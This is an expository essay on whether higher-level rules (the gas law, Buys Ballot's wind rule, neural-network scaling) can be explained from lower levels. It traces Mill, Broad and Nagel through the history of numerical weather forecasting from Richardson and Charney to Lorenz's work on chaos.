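# Higher-level rules in weather, economies and neural networks, and whether they can be explained from the lower level

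## What a higher-level rule is, and how the question was first put (1843–1961)

Many large systems follow higher-level rules, which are regularities in quantities that describe the whole system, such as air pressure, a country's unemployment rate or the error of a computer program. These rules do not refer to the system's parts. The parts and their interactions form the lower level. Since the 1840s, philosophers and scientists have argued over whether, and in what sense, the lower level explains the higher-level rules. The argument began with chemistry and living bodies and now includes economies and artificial neural networks.

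Air is the oldest of the cases. A cubic meter of it at sea level holds about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, which move at several hundred meters a second and collide. Weather maps show the air's pressure rather than its individual molecules. In 1857 the Dutch meteorologist Christophorus Buys Ballot published a rule for reading these maps. Outside the tropics, the wind blows roughly along the lines of equal pressure, not straight from high pressure to low, and in the Northern Hemisphere a person with their back to the wind has the low pressure on their left.

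An economy consists of people and firms. The United States has about 340 million people and about six million firms with employees. In 1962 the American economist Arthur Okun found in postwar figures that for every percentage point by which a quarter's output growth exceeded one percent, the unemployment rate dropped by about 0.3 points. His rule relates growth to unemployment without referring to anyone's decision to hire or quit.

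An artificial neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers (the coded words of a sentence, say) into another (a probability for each word that might come next). The calculation runs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple operation to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. Training sets the weights, starting from random values. A program runs the network on examples, computes its loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps, often hundreds of thousands of times. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next; a probability of 1/2 gives 0.7 and a probability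 of 1/20 gives 3.0. Test loss is the loss on text not used in training.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in 2020, has 175 billion weights. That year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported a rule for such models that uses the number of weights but not their individual values. Given enough data, each tenfold increase in the number of weights lowered the test loss by about 16%.

### Temperature, and three terms that go with it

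A complete description of the cubic meter of air would list three coordinates and three components of velocity for every molecule, or about 1.5 × 10²⁶ numbers, while a thermometer reading is a single number. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with fewer quantities by averaging, grouping or leaving things out. Temperature comes from averaging, since it is proportional to the mean energy with which the molecules move from place to place. No single molecule has a temperature. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in his online notebook *Emergent Properties* that this should not trouble anyone who believes in explanation from the parts, because the temperature and pressure of a gas are still "entirely explicable" from its molecules.

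If two samples of gas differ in temperature, their molecules must differ somewhere in speed. Philosophers use the term supervenience for this relation, in which the whole cannot differ unless something in the parts differs. The converse fails, since countless arrangements of molecules share one temperature (multiple realization). Shalizi points out, using a few lines of set theory, that if each lower-level state goes with exactly one higher-level state, then the higher-level quantity is a function of the lower-level ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia's current entry, *Emergent Properties*, gives a stricter definition, in which anything with the same lower-level properties *necessarily* has the same higher-level ones. The necessity might be absolute, or it might hold only because our world happens to contain a law of nature that ties the two together, and much of the dispute in the 1920s was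 about that difference.

The third term is a closed description, a set of higher-level quantities whose future can be predicted as accurately from their own present values as from the full lower-level detail. If a piston slowly compresses air in an insulated cylinder at 20 °C to half its volume, the temperature rises to about 113 °C. Anyone can compute this from the starting temperature and the two volumes, and knowing the speed of every molecule would not improve the answer. Temperature and volume together therefore form a closed description. Temperature alone does not, because the result depends on how far the piston moves. The pair is also not enough if someone pulls the piston out so fast that the gas rushes after it in a jet, because the prediction then depends on where the gas is and which way it is moving. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a physicist's survey of the subject, treats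 closure as the mark of a well-defined level, where people can describe what happens without looking at the levels above or below. Later researchers turned the idea into formal tests.

### Four meanings of "explained from below"

Someone who asks whether the lower level explains a rule may be asking whether the parts fix the whole. This relation, called supervenience, is easy to satisfy without explaining the rule. For example, a network's weights fix its loss on any given text, but an engineer who has the exact value of every weight is no closer to knowing why loss falls at the rate it does as networks get larger.

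A harder demand is to derive the higher-level rule from the lower-level laws, stating any further assumptions the derivation needs. Without a derivation, one can still simulate the lower level. A computer simulation that tracks a few thousand molecules in a box will show the pressure doubling when the volume halves, but a person reading the output still won't know whether this rule depends on the molecules' mass or shape. Some behavior may be derivable only by simulating it step by step, and philosophers call such behavior weakly emergent.

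Or the person may want to understand why the rule holds. For example, gas molecules in half the space hit the walls twice as often, and a reader can grasp that before seeing any algebra. A proof that checks thousands of cases one at a time may leave readers certain that a rule holds without understanding why. People arguing about reduction often treat two correct claims as if they conflicted. One side shows that the parts determine the whole, and the other replies that nobody can get from the parts to the rule.

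### Mill's line between mechanics and chemistry

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill put the question in its modern form in *A System of Logic* (1843). In the chapter "Of the Composition of Causes", he asked when one can work out the joint effect of several causes from what each would do alone. A body pushed north by one force and east by another ends up exactly where it would have been had the two forces acted in turn. If a stream fills a reservoir while a drain empties it, the level may not change, yet each has had its full effect. Mill called the principle that the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects the Composition of Causes. This principle makes mechanics a deductive science.

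Mill thought chemistry was different in kind. Water shows "not a trace of the properties of hydrogen or of oxygen", and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead. When substances combine, new laws replace most of those they obeyed separately. Mill called these new laws heteropathic, and only experiment can reveal them. He also thought that the separate actions of a living body's ingredients would never add up to the action of the body itself.

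He thought the break was only partial. A compound weighs exactly what its elements weigh, so some laws still hold in every combination. New laws can also add up with one another at their own level. He even hoped that chemists would find general laws connecting the properties of a compound with those of its elements, and he took John Dalton's law of definite proportions (elements combine in fixed ratios by weight) as a first instance.

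Mill classed weather and society with mechanics. In a later part of *A System of Logic* he wrote that rain and sunshine must follow from the known laws of heat, electricity, vaporization and elastic fluids. With complete data, he thought, one could predict the weather at any future time "(saving difficulties of calculation)". He also held that people, unlike hydrogen and oxygen, do not become another kind of substance when they come together. He wrote, "In social phenomena the Composition of Causes is the universal law." Economics and politics should therefore follow from the psychology of individuals, although Mill expected such deductions to yield tendencies, not positive predictions. He thought it would help to study large numbers of people, because what is only probable of one person can be certain of a mass.

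Mill's reasoning wrongly treats being a sum and being deducible as the same property. An effect can follow mathematically from the laws of the parts without being a sum of separate effects, as the orbits of three mutually attracting planets do. People may also keep their individual natures in company without their joint behavior being a sum. For example, a depositor who would otherwise leave her savings in the bank will withdraw them when she sees a queue outside. Mill knew that the elements of a society act on one another, and he used this fact to argue that historical comparisons cannot isolate the cause of a nation's wealth, but he did not use it to question his own claim that social effects add up.

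### Broad's archangel

George Henry Lewes, an English critic and philosopher, named Mill's heteropathic effects "emergent" in 1875, as Vintiadis recounts in *Emergence*. The most careful statement of the doctrine came fifty years later, in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* by the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925). Broad began by correcting Mill. He argued that predicting what a whole will do requires knowing both how its parts behave separately and the law by which those behaviors combine, and that this law can never be deduced from the separate behaviors. For example, two taps that each deliver a known amount of water per minute when running alone may not deliver the sum when running together. They may share a pipe, so that each runs slower when the other is open, or one may be hot and the other cold, so that the volume changes on mixing. Even the rule for adding forces came from experiment.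 Mechanics looks purely deductive only because physicists have checked one simple law of combination on so many different systems that they forget they are using it.

Chemists in 1925 had no such general law. They could learn the properties of silver chloride only by examining silver chloride itself, not by studying the pure elements or their other compounds. Broad allowed that this might be mere ignorance, but he wanted to describe what the world would be like if it were not. He called the behavior of a whole made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R emergent if no one could deduce it, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in other arrangements.

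To set aside human limits, he imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can perform any calculation and see atoms. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can work out the properties of silver chloride without observing a sample, but if chemistry is emergent, it has to observe one. The mechanistic case is like a clock, whose behavior a person who knows about springs and wheels can predict without having seen one. Philosophers now call the emergent case strong emergence, meaning that the higher-level behavior could not be deduced from the parts even in principle.

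Broad accepted supervenience, the view that the parts fix the properties of the whole. He wrote that the properties of silver chloride are "completely determined" by those of silver and chlorine, in the sense that whenever the elements combine in that way, the properties appear. But he denied that the properties of the whole could be derived from those of the parts. He thought the two levels were connected by an additional law of nature, which does not follow from the laws of physics. This is a "trans-ordinal" law, since it connects one order of things with the next. The 2002 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* treats the archangel's failure to predict as a symptom of these additional laws, not as the definition of emergence. This reading seems right, and it separates Broad from anyone who calls a thing emergent merely because it is hard to calculate.

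He left scientists to settle whether emergence applied to anything in chemistry or biology, and offered silver chloride only as the most plausible candidate. He made an exception for sensory qualities. In a fully mechanistic world, the archangel could deduce the structure of ammonia and its effects on the lining of the nose, but even then would not know what ammonia smells like.

### The chemical bond

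Physicists soon explained from the lower level how two hydrogen atoms bond. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published an equation for the behavior of electrons in atoms, and in 1927 two German physicists, Walter Heitler and Fritz London, applied it to the simplest molecule, two hydrogen atoms. The lower level here is two protons and two electrons, with the ordinary electrical forces between them. Quantum mechanics supplied a new way to combine these parts. Because electrons are indistinguishable, the description of the pair has to include both the state with electron 1 at the left proton and electron 2 at the right, and the state with the two exchanged. Heitler and London combined these states and computed the energy at each distance between the protons. When the electrons' spins are opposed, the energy has a minimum, so the atoms settle at a definite separation and pulling them apart takes energy.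 When the spins are parallel, there is no such minimum and the atoms repel. Heitler and London used the same reasoning to show why a third hydrogen atom does not join the pair.

Their method gives about two-thirds of the measured strength of the bond, which by itself might have left room for doubt. In 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge repeated the calculation with a more flexible description of the electrons and came within about one percent of the measured value.

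Nobody had yet deduced the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine. But Broad's case had rested on the absence of any general law by which the behavior of elements combines into the behavior of compounds, and physicists now had such a law, which they had tested on single atoms before applying it to molecules. Broad's archangel could now, in principle, derive the behavior of compounds, although Broad's argument that it could not predict the smell of ammonia was unaffected. In 1929 Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that they led to equations too complicated to solve. Mill had described the same kind of obstacle in predicting the weather, as "difficulties of calculation". Vintiadis dates the end of claims for emergence in chemistry and biology from this period, with molecular biology completing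 what quantum mechanics had begun, although according to the Stanford entry some philosophers have since reopened the chemical case.

### Nagel's model and the gas law

Chemistry seemed to be becoming part of physics, and philosophers wanted to know exactly what happens when one science absorbs part of another. Ernest Nagel, of Columbia University, gave the standard answer in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He held that a higher-level theory is reduced to a lower-level one when its laws can be deduced from the lower-level laws together with bridge principles, which are statements linking terms that appear only in the higher-level theory to lower-level terms. Bridge principles are needed because no valid argument can end in a conclusion about temperature if its premises never mention temperature.

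Nagel's example was the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, where P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature measured from absolute zero, and k a constant equal to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. The lower level consists of molecules of mass m that obey Newton's laws of motion.

Put N molecules in a cubic box with sides of length L. Assume that they take up no appreciable room, exert no forces on one another at a distance, and bounce off the walls without losing energy. A molecule that moves toward one wall at speed vₓ reverses on impact, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ. It returns to the same wall after traveling 2L, which takes a time of 2L/vₓ. Its average push on the wall is the first quantity divided by the second, mvₓ²/L. Add up the pushes of all N molecules, divide by the area of the wall, L², and the pressure comes out as

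P = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the molecules. Now assume that no direction of motion is favored. The average of vₓ² is then one-third of the average of v², the square of the full speed, and

PV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩ = ⅔N⟨½mv²⟩.

The derivation so far uses only mechanics and averaging, without temperature. Temperature enters through the bridge principle that the mean energy of motion of a molecule, ⟨½mv²⟩, equals (3/2)kT. Substituting this gives PV = NkT. For one cubic meter at sea-level pressure and 20 °C, the formula gives N = 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, the number at the start of this section's first example.

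The premises are of three kinds. Newton's laws belong to the lower level. The assumptions about size and forces are idealizations, and are false of every real gas. The assumption that the molecules move in no preferred direction is a claim about the state they are in, and Newton's laws would also permit all of them to fly the same way at once. It holds in practice because almost every possible arrangement of so many molecules very nearly satisfies it. Derivations from the lower level regularly need a statistical premise like this, which the lower-level laws do not supply.

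Nagel allowed that a bridge principle might be a matter of meaning, a convention or a factual discovery. For temperature, there is good evidence that it is a discovery. Mechanics implies that two gases in contact will exchange energy through collisions until their molecules, heavy or light, have the same mean energy of motion, and bodies in contact do reach the same temperature. Other bridge principles may have no such support. If any true statement linking the levels can serve as a bridge, Broad's trans-ordinal laws can too, and a property he would have called emergent counts as reduced once someone adds its brute law to the premises. Deduction in Nagel's sense therefore explains a higher-level rule only when there is some independent reason to accept the bridge.

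Philosophers most often raised a different objection. Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher of science, argued in 1962 that the higher-level laws in the textbook examples are, strictly speaking, false. Galileo's law gives falling bodies a constant acceleration, but Newton's theory implies that the acceleration grows slightly as they near the ground. The gas law is less accurate still. A substance that obeyed it exactly could never condense, yet carbon dioxide at room temperature turns liquid at less than sixty times atmospheric pressure. Since true premises cannot validly yield a false conclusion, a true lower-level theory cannot imply these laws. When physicists drop the convenient idealizations, they deduce a corrected law that resembles the old one. Feyerabend concluded that the old law has been replaced rather than explained.

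Kenneth Schaffner, an American philosopher, answered in 1967 that the lower-level theory has to yield a corrected version of the higher-level law, and that this version has to be strongly analogous to the original. Nagel later accepted that reductions usually involve approximation of this kind. Schaffner's answer is convincing for gases, because the correction explains why the simple law works and where it stops working. Molecules take up room and attract one another, and in 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals added a term for each effect to the equation. Together the two terms change the result by less than one part in a thousand in air at sea level, but they dominate in carbon dioxide close to condensing. Schaffner gave no general measure of how strong the analogy must be. The lower-level theory provides an estimate of the error for gases, but where it provides none, whether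 a rule has been explained or replaced is a matter of judgment.

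## How weather forecasting learned to leave out detail (1904–1955)

Buys Ballot's rule for the wind came from observations and gave forecasters no way to calculate the next day's weather. They used the recent movement of storms to judge, by eye and experience, where the storms would go next. In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed to calculate the weather from physical laws. He wrote that a rational forecast requires "sufficiently accurate knowledge" of the atmosphere's present state and equally good knowledge of the laws by which one state develops from another (quoted in Peter Lynch's *Richardson's Forecast*, 2004).

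Bjerknes described the air at each point by seven numbers: pressure, temperature, density, humidity and three components of wind. Seven equations govern them. Three come from Newton's second law, one for each direction of motion. A fourth, the gas law, links pressure to density and temperature, and the remaining three track mass, energy and water. The lower level here is air treated as a continuous fluid, divided into parcels that are tiny compared with a storm but contain enormous numbers of molecules. Meteorologists took the fluid equations as given and left their derivation from colliding molecules to physicists.

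Mill had thought that only missing data and "difficulties of calculation" prevented such forecasts. Both were serious obstacles, but the first large attempt failed for another reason. It gave an absurd answer even though its equations were correct and the calculation contained no important mistakes.

### Margules's warning and Richardson's forecast

Max Margules, a meteorologist in Vienna, explained the danger in the same year. Air pressure at the ground is the weight of the air above each square meter, so it changes only when the column overhead gains or loses air. Margules asked whether one could forecast pressure by measuring the winds and subtracting the outflow of air from the inflow.

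Lynch gives the example of a box of air above a square of ground 15 km on a side, with a surface pressure of 1,000 hectopascals (hPa), or 100,000 pascals. Suppose a west wind enters the box 1 m/s faster than it leaves. Every second the box gains a slice of air one meter thick, and since the box is 15,000 meters long, its mass grows by one part in 15,000. The pressure rises by the same fraction, which is about 7 pascals a second. If the inflow continued, the pressure would double in 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours.

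Ordinary weather changes the pressure by about 0.01 pascals a second. To calculate a change that small from the winds, an observer would have to know the difference between inflow and outflow to within a millimeter or two per second. Margules concluded that this method could not work. According to Lynch, Margules also thought forecasting was immoral and bad for a meteorologist's character.

The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried the method anyway. He had apparently not read Margules's paper, although the library of the British Meteorological Office had held a copy since 1905. He did the work in France between 1916 and 1918, while driving an ambulance for a Quaker unit. He divided the atmosphere into columns 200 km from north to south and three degrees of longitude wide, and cut each column into five layers. He replaced every rate of change in the equations with a difference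 between neighboring values, so that a person with a slide rule could solve them. He started from observations made on the morning of 20 May 1910.

Richardson calculated how fast conditions were changing in two columns of air over central Europe and multiplied by six hours. He got a pressure rise of 145 hPa in Bavaria, where the actual pressure had hardly changed. He published the result in 1922 in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, called it a "glaring error", and blamed the wind measurements.

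Richardson's arithmetic was sound. In *Margules' Tendency Equation and Richardson's Forecast*, Lynch added up the flow of air through the four sides of his column and found a pressure rise of 0.675 pascals a second, or 145.8 hPa over six hours. All five layers of the column were gaining air at once, whereas in the real atmosphere, layers that gain air usually lie above or below layers that lose it, so the total hardly changes.

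### Fast waves and slow weather

The fluid equations describe several kinds of motion. If air piles up in one place, its extra weight pushes air outward, the outflow overshoots, and the disturbance spreads as a gravity wave, like ripples on a pond. The fastest gravity waves travel at about 300 m/s. Depressions and highs, the large systems on a weather map, drift at about the speed of the wind and take days to develop. Gravity waves in the atmosphere are normally weak, but small errors in measured winds and pressures are enough to put strong ones into a forecaster's data.

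Richardson had calculated the slope of such a wave. Pressure can rise by 0.7 pascals a second for a few minutes in a violent local storm, but he mistakenly extended that rate over six hours. Similarly, if someone saw a wave lift the sea at one meter a second and assumed the rise would continue until high tide six hours later, they would predict a tide of more than 21 km.

Lynch, in *The Origins of Computer Weather Prediction and Climate Modeling*, describes a test of this diagnosis. He programmed a computer with Richardson's method, leaving out minor physical processes, and the original data gave a predicted pressure change of almost exactly 145 hPa. After he filtered rapid oscillations out of the same data, the predicted change fell below 1 hPa. Only the starting data differed between the two runs, so the error came from the data, not the equations.

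Richardson was therefore partly right to blame the winds. But better winds alone would not have been enough, because the winds also have to fit the pressures. *Richardson’s forecast*, a book chapter with the same title as Lynch's talk, shows that the force of the pressure differences and the deflection due to the Earth's rotation, which normally almost cancel, were far from balanced in his data. In the two highest layers, both pushed the air eastward. Setting the net inflow to zero at the start would have helped only briefly, since the unbalanced forces would soon have created new inflows.

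Felix Exner, a colleague of Margules in Vienna, had avoided the problem in 1908 by never calculating inflow minus outflow. He assumed instead that wind and pressure were in balance. He worked out an average west wind from temperature measurements and assumed that it carried the pressure pattern along, with a correction for steady heating. For the four hours before midnight on 3 January 1895, his map of pressure changes agreed reasonably well with the observed one. This was a single case, and the method could not have handled a storm that was growing or turning, but it gave Exner a usable forecast with far less physics than Richardson used.

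### Deriving the wind rule

The balance that Exner assumed is the reason for Buys Ballot's rule, and it follows from Newton's second law once one compares the sizes of the terms. For air moving east at speed u and north at speed v, the eastward equation is

du/dt = fv − (1/ρ) ∂p/∂x + friction,

where ρ is the density of the air and ∂p/∂x is the rate at which pressure rises toward the east. The term fv is the Coriolis effect: seen from the rotating Earth, moving air curves to the right in the Northern Hemisphere. Its strength depends on latitude φ through f = 2Ω sin φ, where Ω is the Earth's rate of rotation, 7.29 × 10⁻⁵ radians per second.

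In the next step, called scale analysis, meteorologists substitute typical values for the motion they care about and see which terms are large. For a depression in middle latitudes, the wind speed U is about 10 m/s, the distance L over which conditions change is about 1,000 km, the pressure varies by about 10 hPa, f is about 10⁻⁴ per second, and ρ is about 1 kg per cubic meter. Air crosses the system in a time of L/U, so its velocity changes at a rate of about U²/L.

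| Term | Estimate | Size in m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Coriolis effect | fU | 10⁻³ |
| Pressure force | (pressure variation)/ρL | 10⁻³ |
| Acceleration of the air | U²/L | 10⁻⁴ |
| Correction for the Earth's curvature | U²/(Earth's radius) | 10⁻⁵ |

More than about a kilometer above the ground, friction is small as well. The two largest terms must therefore nearly cancel, and the same holds for the northward equation. The result is geostrophic balance. The pressure force pulls the air toward low pressure, the Coriolis effect pulls it equally hard the other way, and since the Coriolis effect always acts at right angles to the motion, the wind has to blow along the lines of equal pressure. In the Northern Hemisphere the low is on the left, as Buys Ballot found. Its speed is

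V = (1/ρf) × (change of pressure per meter across the lines).

At 45° latitude, f is 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ per second. If the pressure changes by 1 hPa in 100 km, the gradient is 10⁻³ pascals per meter, and with an air density of 1.2 kg per cubic meter the calculated wind speed is about 8 m/s. So the derivation gives the wind's speed as well as the direction that Buys Ballot had observed.

Dividing the acceleration, U²/L, by the Coriolis term, fU, gives an estimate of the rule's error. This ratio, U/fL, is called the Rossby number, after the Swedish-American meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby. For the depression above it is 0.1, so the rule should hold to within roughly ten percent. Five degrees from the equator, f is about an eighth of its value at 45°, so the same system has a Rossby number of about 0.8 and the rule is useless. In a tornado with winds of 50 m/s at 100 meters from its center, the number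 is about 5,000. The Earth's rotation hardly matters there, and the pressure force keeps the air on its circular path. Close to the ground the rule fails because of friction, which the Rossby number does not measure. Friction slows the wind, which weakens the Coriolis effect, so the air drifts across the isobars toward low pressure.

Richardson had also compared the terms, listing in his book the greatest value that each ordinarily reaches, with pressure varying by a tenth of its average. At those values the acceleration is as large as the Coriolis effect, so no balance appears. His estimates were reasonable for extreme weather, but the weather on 20 May 1910 was quiet.

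### Charney's filter

Geostrophic balance cannot produce a forecast by itself, because it relates the wind to the pressure at the same moment. A geostrophic wind could not be used in Margules's method either, because it carries almost exactly as much air into a column as out of it, and the small difference determines the pressure change. The American meteorologist Jule Charney solved the problem in Oslo in 1947 and published the solution the next year. His colleague Phillips (1995), in the memoir *Jule Gregory Charney*, calls the result probably the most rewarding development in meteorology and oceanography since the First World War.

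Charney tracked the air's vorticity, or local rate of spin, instead of where air accumulates. He assumed that the wind stays close to geostrophic balance and that pressure equals the weight of the air above. He also used two quantities that each parcel of air keeps as it travels. Potential temperature is the temperature the parcel would have if it were brought to a standard pressure, and potential vorticity is its spin corrected for the stretching or squashing of the air column. Under these assumptions, the pressure map determines the wind, the wind carries the spin along, and the new pattern of spin determines the next pressure map. Meteorologists say that Charney's equations filter out gravity waves, because these waves require wind and pressure to oscillate against each other, and in his equations the pressure always determines the wind.

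The computers of the day could not handle even this system in three dimensions, so Charney reduced it to a single level about 5 km up, where the pressure is near 500 hPa. There the rule becomes

d(ζ + f)/dt = 0.

Here ζ is the spin of the air relative to the ground, and f is the spin it has from the Earth's rotation. A parcel of air keeps the same total, ζ + f, as it moves. Because the wind is nearly geostrophic, ζ depends only on z, the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hPa. Where z is lower than at the surrounding points, the air turns counterclockwise. The next map of z can therefore be calculated from the current one alone. This description is closed to the extent that the approximations hold, which had not yet been tested.

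Filtering out gravity waves also reduced the computation needed. A calculation on a grid becomes unstable if a wave can cross too much of a grid square in one time step. Gravity waves travel at 300 m/s, so a one-day forecast that included them would have needed steps of 15 minutes or less, nearly a hundred in all. With the waves filtered out, three-hour steps were short enough.

### The ENIAC forecasts

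Charney tested the one-level equation in 1950 with the Norwegian meteorologist Ragnar Fjørtoft and the mathematician John von Neumann, who had started a weather project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They borrowed time on ENIAC, a US Army electronic computer. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann, 1950) reports four 24-hour forecasts, starting from Weather Bureau charts for 5, 30 and 31 January and 13 February 1949. The grid covered North America, the Atlantic and part of Europe, with points 736 km apart, the finest spacing that ENIAC's small memory allowed. Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, and much of that time was spent sorting and feeding in punched cards.

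The forecast for 5 January was poor everywhere. It moved an intense storm over the United States much too slowly and distorted its shape. The 30 January forecast correctly shifted the winds over North America and deepened a trough of low pressure over the North Sea, but it missed a strong circulation that developed off the American east coast. The forecast for 31 January was the best, and the one for 13 February was hard to judge because the main changes took place over oceans with few observations. Across the four cases, 16 of 20 troughs moved too slowly.

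Charney and colleagues tried to separate the faults of the equation from those of the grid. On 31 January, the computed rise near Newfoundland was about 600 feet too large, and the air there had lost spin in a way the equation forbids, so the coarse grid must have been responsible. They also blamed the grid for most of the failure on 5 January, because the storm was not much larger than the distance between grid points. They traced the missed circulation of 30 January to the equation. Storms can draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and a model with one level has no such contrast. A trial calculation that included temperature better predicted the strength and position of the falls in pressure near the coast.

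Charney sent the maps to Richardson, who asked his wife whether the forecasts or the starting maps looked more like the weather that followed. This was a sensible test, because a forecaster can always predict no change. According to Richardson's reply, quoted by Phillips, she preferred the forecasts "on average, but only slightly". Richardson still called the work an enormous scientific advance over his own work. Frierson (2014) calls the maps "not that impressive" in the university lectures *Atmospheric Motions II*. Four forecasts were too few to establish how accurate the method was, but they showed that a calculation with one variable, started from real data, produced changes of roughly the right size and often in the right place.

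Charney's group then ran two- and three-level models on a faster computer in Princeton. After some tuning, these reproduced the growth of a severe American storm of November 1950. Reproducing a known storm is weaker evidence than forecasting one in advance, but weather services began routine forecasting without waiting for stronger evidence. The Swedish air force started in December 1954, forecasting for the North Atlantic three times a week with a one-level model. A joint unit of the US Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy followed in May 1955 with a three-level model.

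### Whether the fluid equations explain the rule

There is a good case for calling this reduction. Pressure, wind and density already appear in the fluid equations, so deriving the wind rule needs no bridge principle of the kind Nagel required for temperature. The Rossby number measures how far the simple rule departs from the corrected one, and Schaffner's account lacked such a measure. Other meteorologists had used pieces of the same approximation before Charney, and Arnt Eliassen in Oslo had already written down an equivalent system. Phillips credits Charney with in effect proving, by scale analysis, that the pieces formed a consistent approximation. The unfiltered equations contain the slow weather too. If Richardson had been able to take many short time steps, his pressures would have jumped about, but their averages would have been reasonable.

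On the other view, choosing the scale requires knowledge that the lower level does not supply. The fluid equations apply equally to sound, gravity waves, tornadoes and depressions, and nothing in them marks depressions as the signal and the rest as noise. The values of 10 m/s and 1,000 km came from weather maps. In *The Use of the Primitive Equations of Motion in Numerical Prediction* (1955), Charney bases the claim that slow motions hold most of the energy on "what can be inferred from available observations". Like the gas law's assumption that molecules favor no direction, this claim is a premise about the state of the system that does not follow from the laws.

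Forecasters who returned to the fuller equations, as the US service did in 1966, still needed this knowledge, but applied it to the starting data instead. Charney had shown why in the same 1955 paper by using the fuller equations to calculate an artificial flow twice. The flow stayed almost steady for 48 hours when he matched the pressures to the winds using a balance that allows for the air's curved path. With simple geostrophic balance, gravity waves appeared and the kinetic energy fluctuated by about 14 percent.

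A defender of reduction can answer that the fluid equations, together with facts about sunlight and the Earth's rotation, ought to yield the scale as well. Charney had made some progress toward showing this. In his doctoral thesis of 1946 he calculated which disturbances of the west wind grow, and the winds, temperatures and pressures he found in a growing wave agreed well with observations. In 1955 he suggested that fast waves stay weak because the atmosphere's main sources of energy vary too slowly to excite them. Phillips later heated a simple model more at the equator than at the poles, and it developed westerlies, trade winds and storms that he had not built into it. But Charney's thesis had dropped sound and gravity waves from the start as "meteorologically unimportant", and Phillips used equations that filtered them out, so neither calculation could show that the full equations keep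 the fast waves small.

A calculation without the filter could settle that point, because the amount of energy in each kind of motion is a fact about the atmosphere. But which motions a forecaster should keep depends partly on what the forecast is for. Frierson's lectures cover a windstorm in western Nevada on 19 December 2008, when gravity waves downwind of the mountains brought gusts of 140 miles an hour and damaged a Weather Service radar. Charney's filter would have removed those waves from the forecast.

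## Small-scale motion and the limits of forecasts (1956–1999)

A computer grid removes far more from a forecast than Charney's filter did. The ENIAC forecasts could not represent thunderstorms, and today's best global models, with points about 10 km apart, still cannot represent gusts. This causes two separate problems. Forecasters cannot observe the starting state of the missing motions, and errors in that state spread to larger scales until they spoil the forecast. Forecasters must also supply a formula for the average effect of the missing motions on the rest of the air.

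### Lorenz's three equations

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied the spread of errors first in a system with no small scales at all. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, considered a layer of fluid heated from below, which turns over in rolls. His colleague Barry Saltzman had described the rolls by a larger set of equations and found cases in which all but three of the variables died away. Lorenz kept those three:

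dX/dt = −10X + 10Y
dY/dt = −XZ + 28X − Y
dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X is the strength of the rolling motion, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady decrease with height. The products XZ and XY appear because moving fluid carries heat with it. Lorenz warned that three variables were too few to describe strong convection realistically, but he wanted the simplest system he could find that follows exact rules and never repeats itself.

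His computer took about a second per step. For about 1,650 steps the flow mostly oscillated around a steady state, with slowly growing swings, and then the rolls began to reverse direction at irregular intervals. Lorenz nevertheless found that the height of each peak in Z determined the height of the next, to within the rounding of the printout. He simplified the relation by rescaling the heights to lie between 0 and 1. In the simplified version, a peak of height M is followed by one of height 2M if M is below one-half, and by one of height 2 − 2M if M is above one-half.

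Two runs of this rule, one started at 0.300 and the other at 0.301, reach 0.600 and 0.602 after one peak, 0.800 and 0.796 after two, and 0.400 and 0.528 after seven. The gap doubles with each peak. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of 0.1 therefore gets six good peaks from a starting error of 0.001, seven from half that error, and sixteen from an error of one in a million. Each halving of the starting error adds one more good peak, with no limit on the total.

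Lorenz also argued more generally that a system with a limited number of variables that stays within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then nearly repeat its history. So a system that never settles into repetition must amplify small differences. The weather apparently never settles this way, and since observations are never exact, precise forecasts must fail beyond some point in the future. Lorenz could not say how far ahead that point was, and wrote that it might be "a few days or a few centuries".

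### Why smaller errors may buy less and less time

In a 1972 talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. The climate physicist Tim Palmer argues in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that most people connect this talk with the wrong paper, and that Lorenz was describing his 1969 result about flows that contain eddies of many sizes. Lorenz had proposed that in such a flow, two nearly identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

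The reason is that small eddies change faster than large ones. An error in eddies of one size needs roughly the time in which those eddies turn over to disturb eddies twice as large. In fully developed turbulence, the speed of an eddy grows only as the cube root of its size, so its turnover time, size divided by speed, grows as size to the power 2/3. Halving the size divides the time by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. If T is the time at the largest scale, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest ones after

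T × (1 + 2^(−2/3) + 2^(−4/3) + …) = T / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7T.

Palmer had used this scaling twenty years earlier, in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*. The first five terms give 90 percent of the total. If instruments could remove every error down to one-sixteenth of the largest scale, making them 32 times finer would extend the forecast by only a tenth. If the time were instead the same at every scale, the series would be T + T + T + …, which has no limit. Each halving would then add the same amount of time, as in the three equations of 1963.

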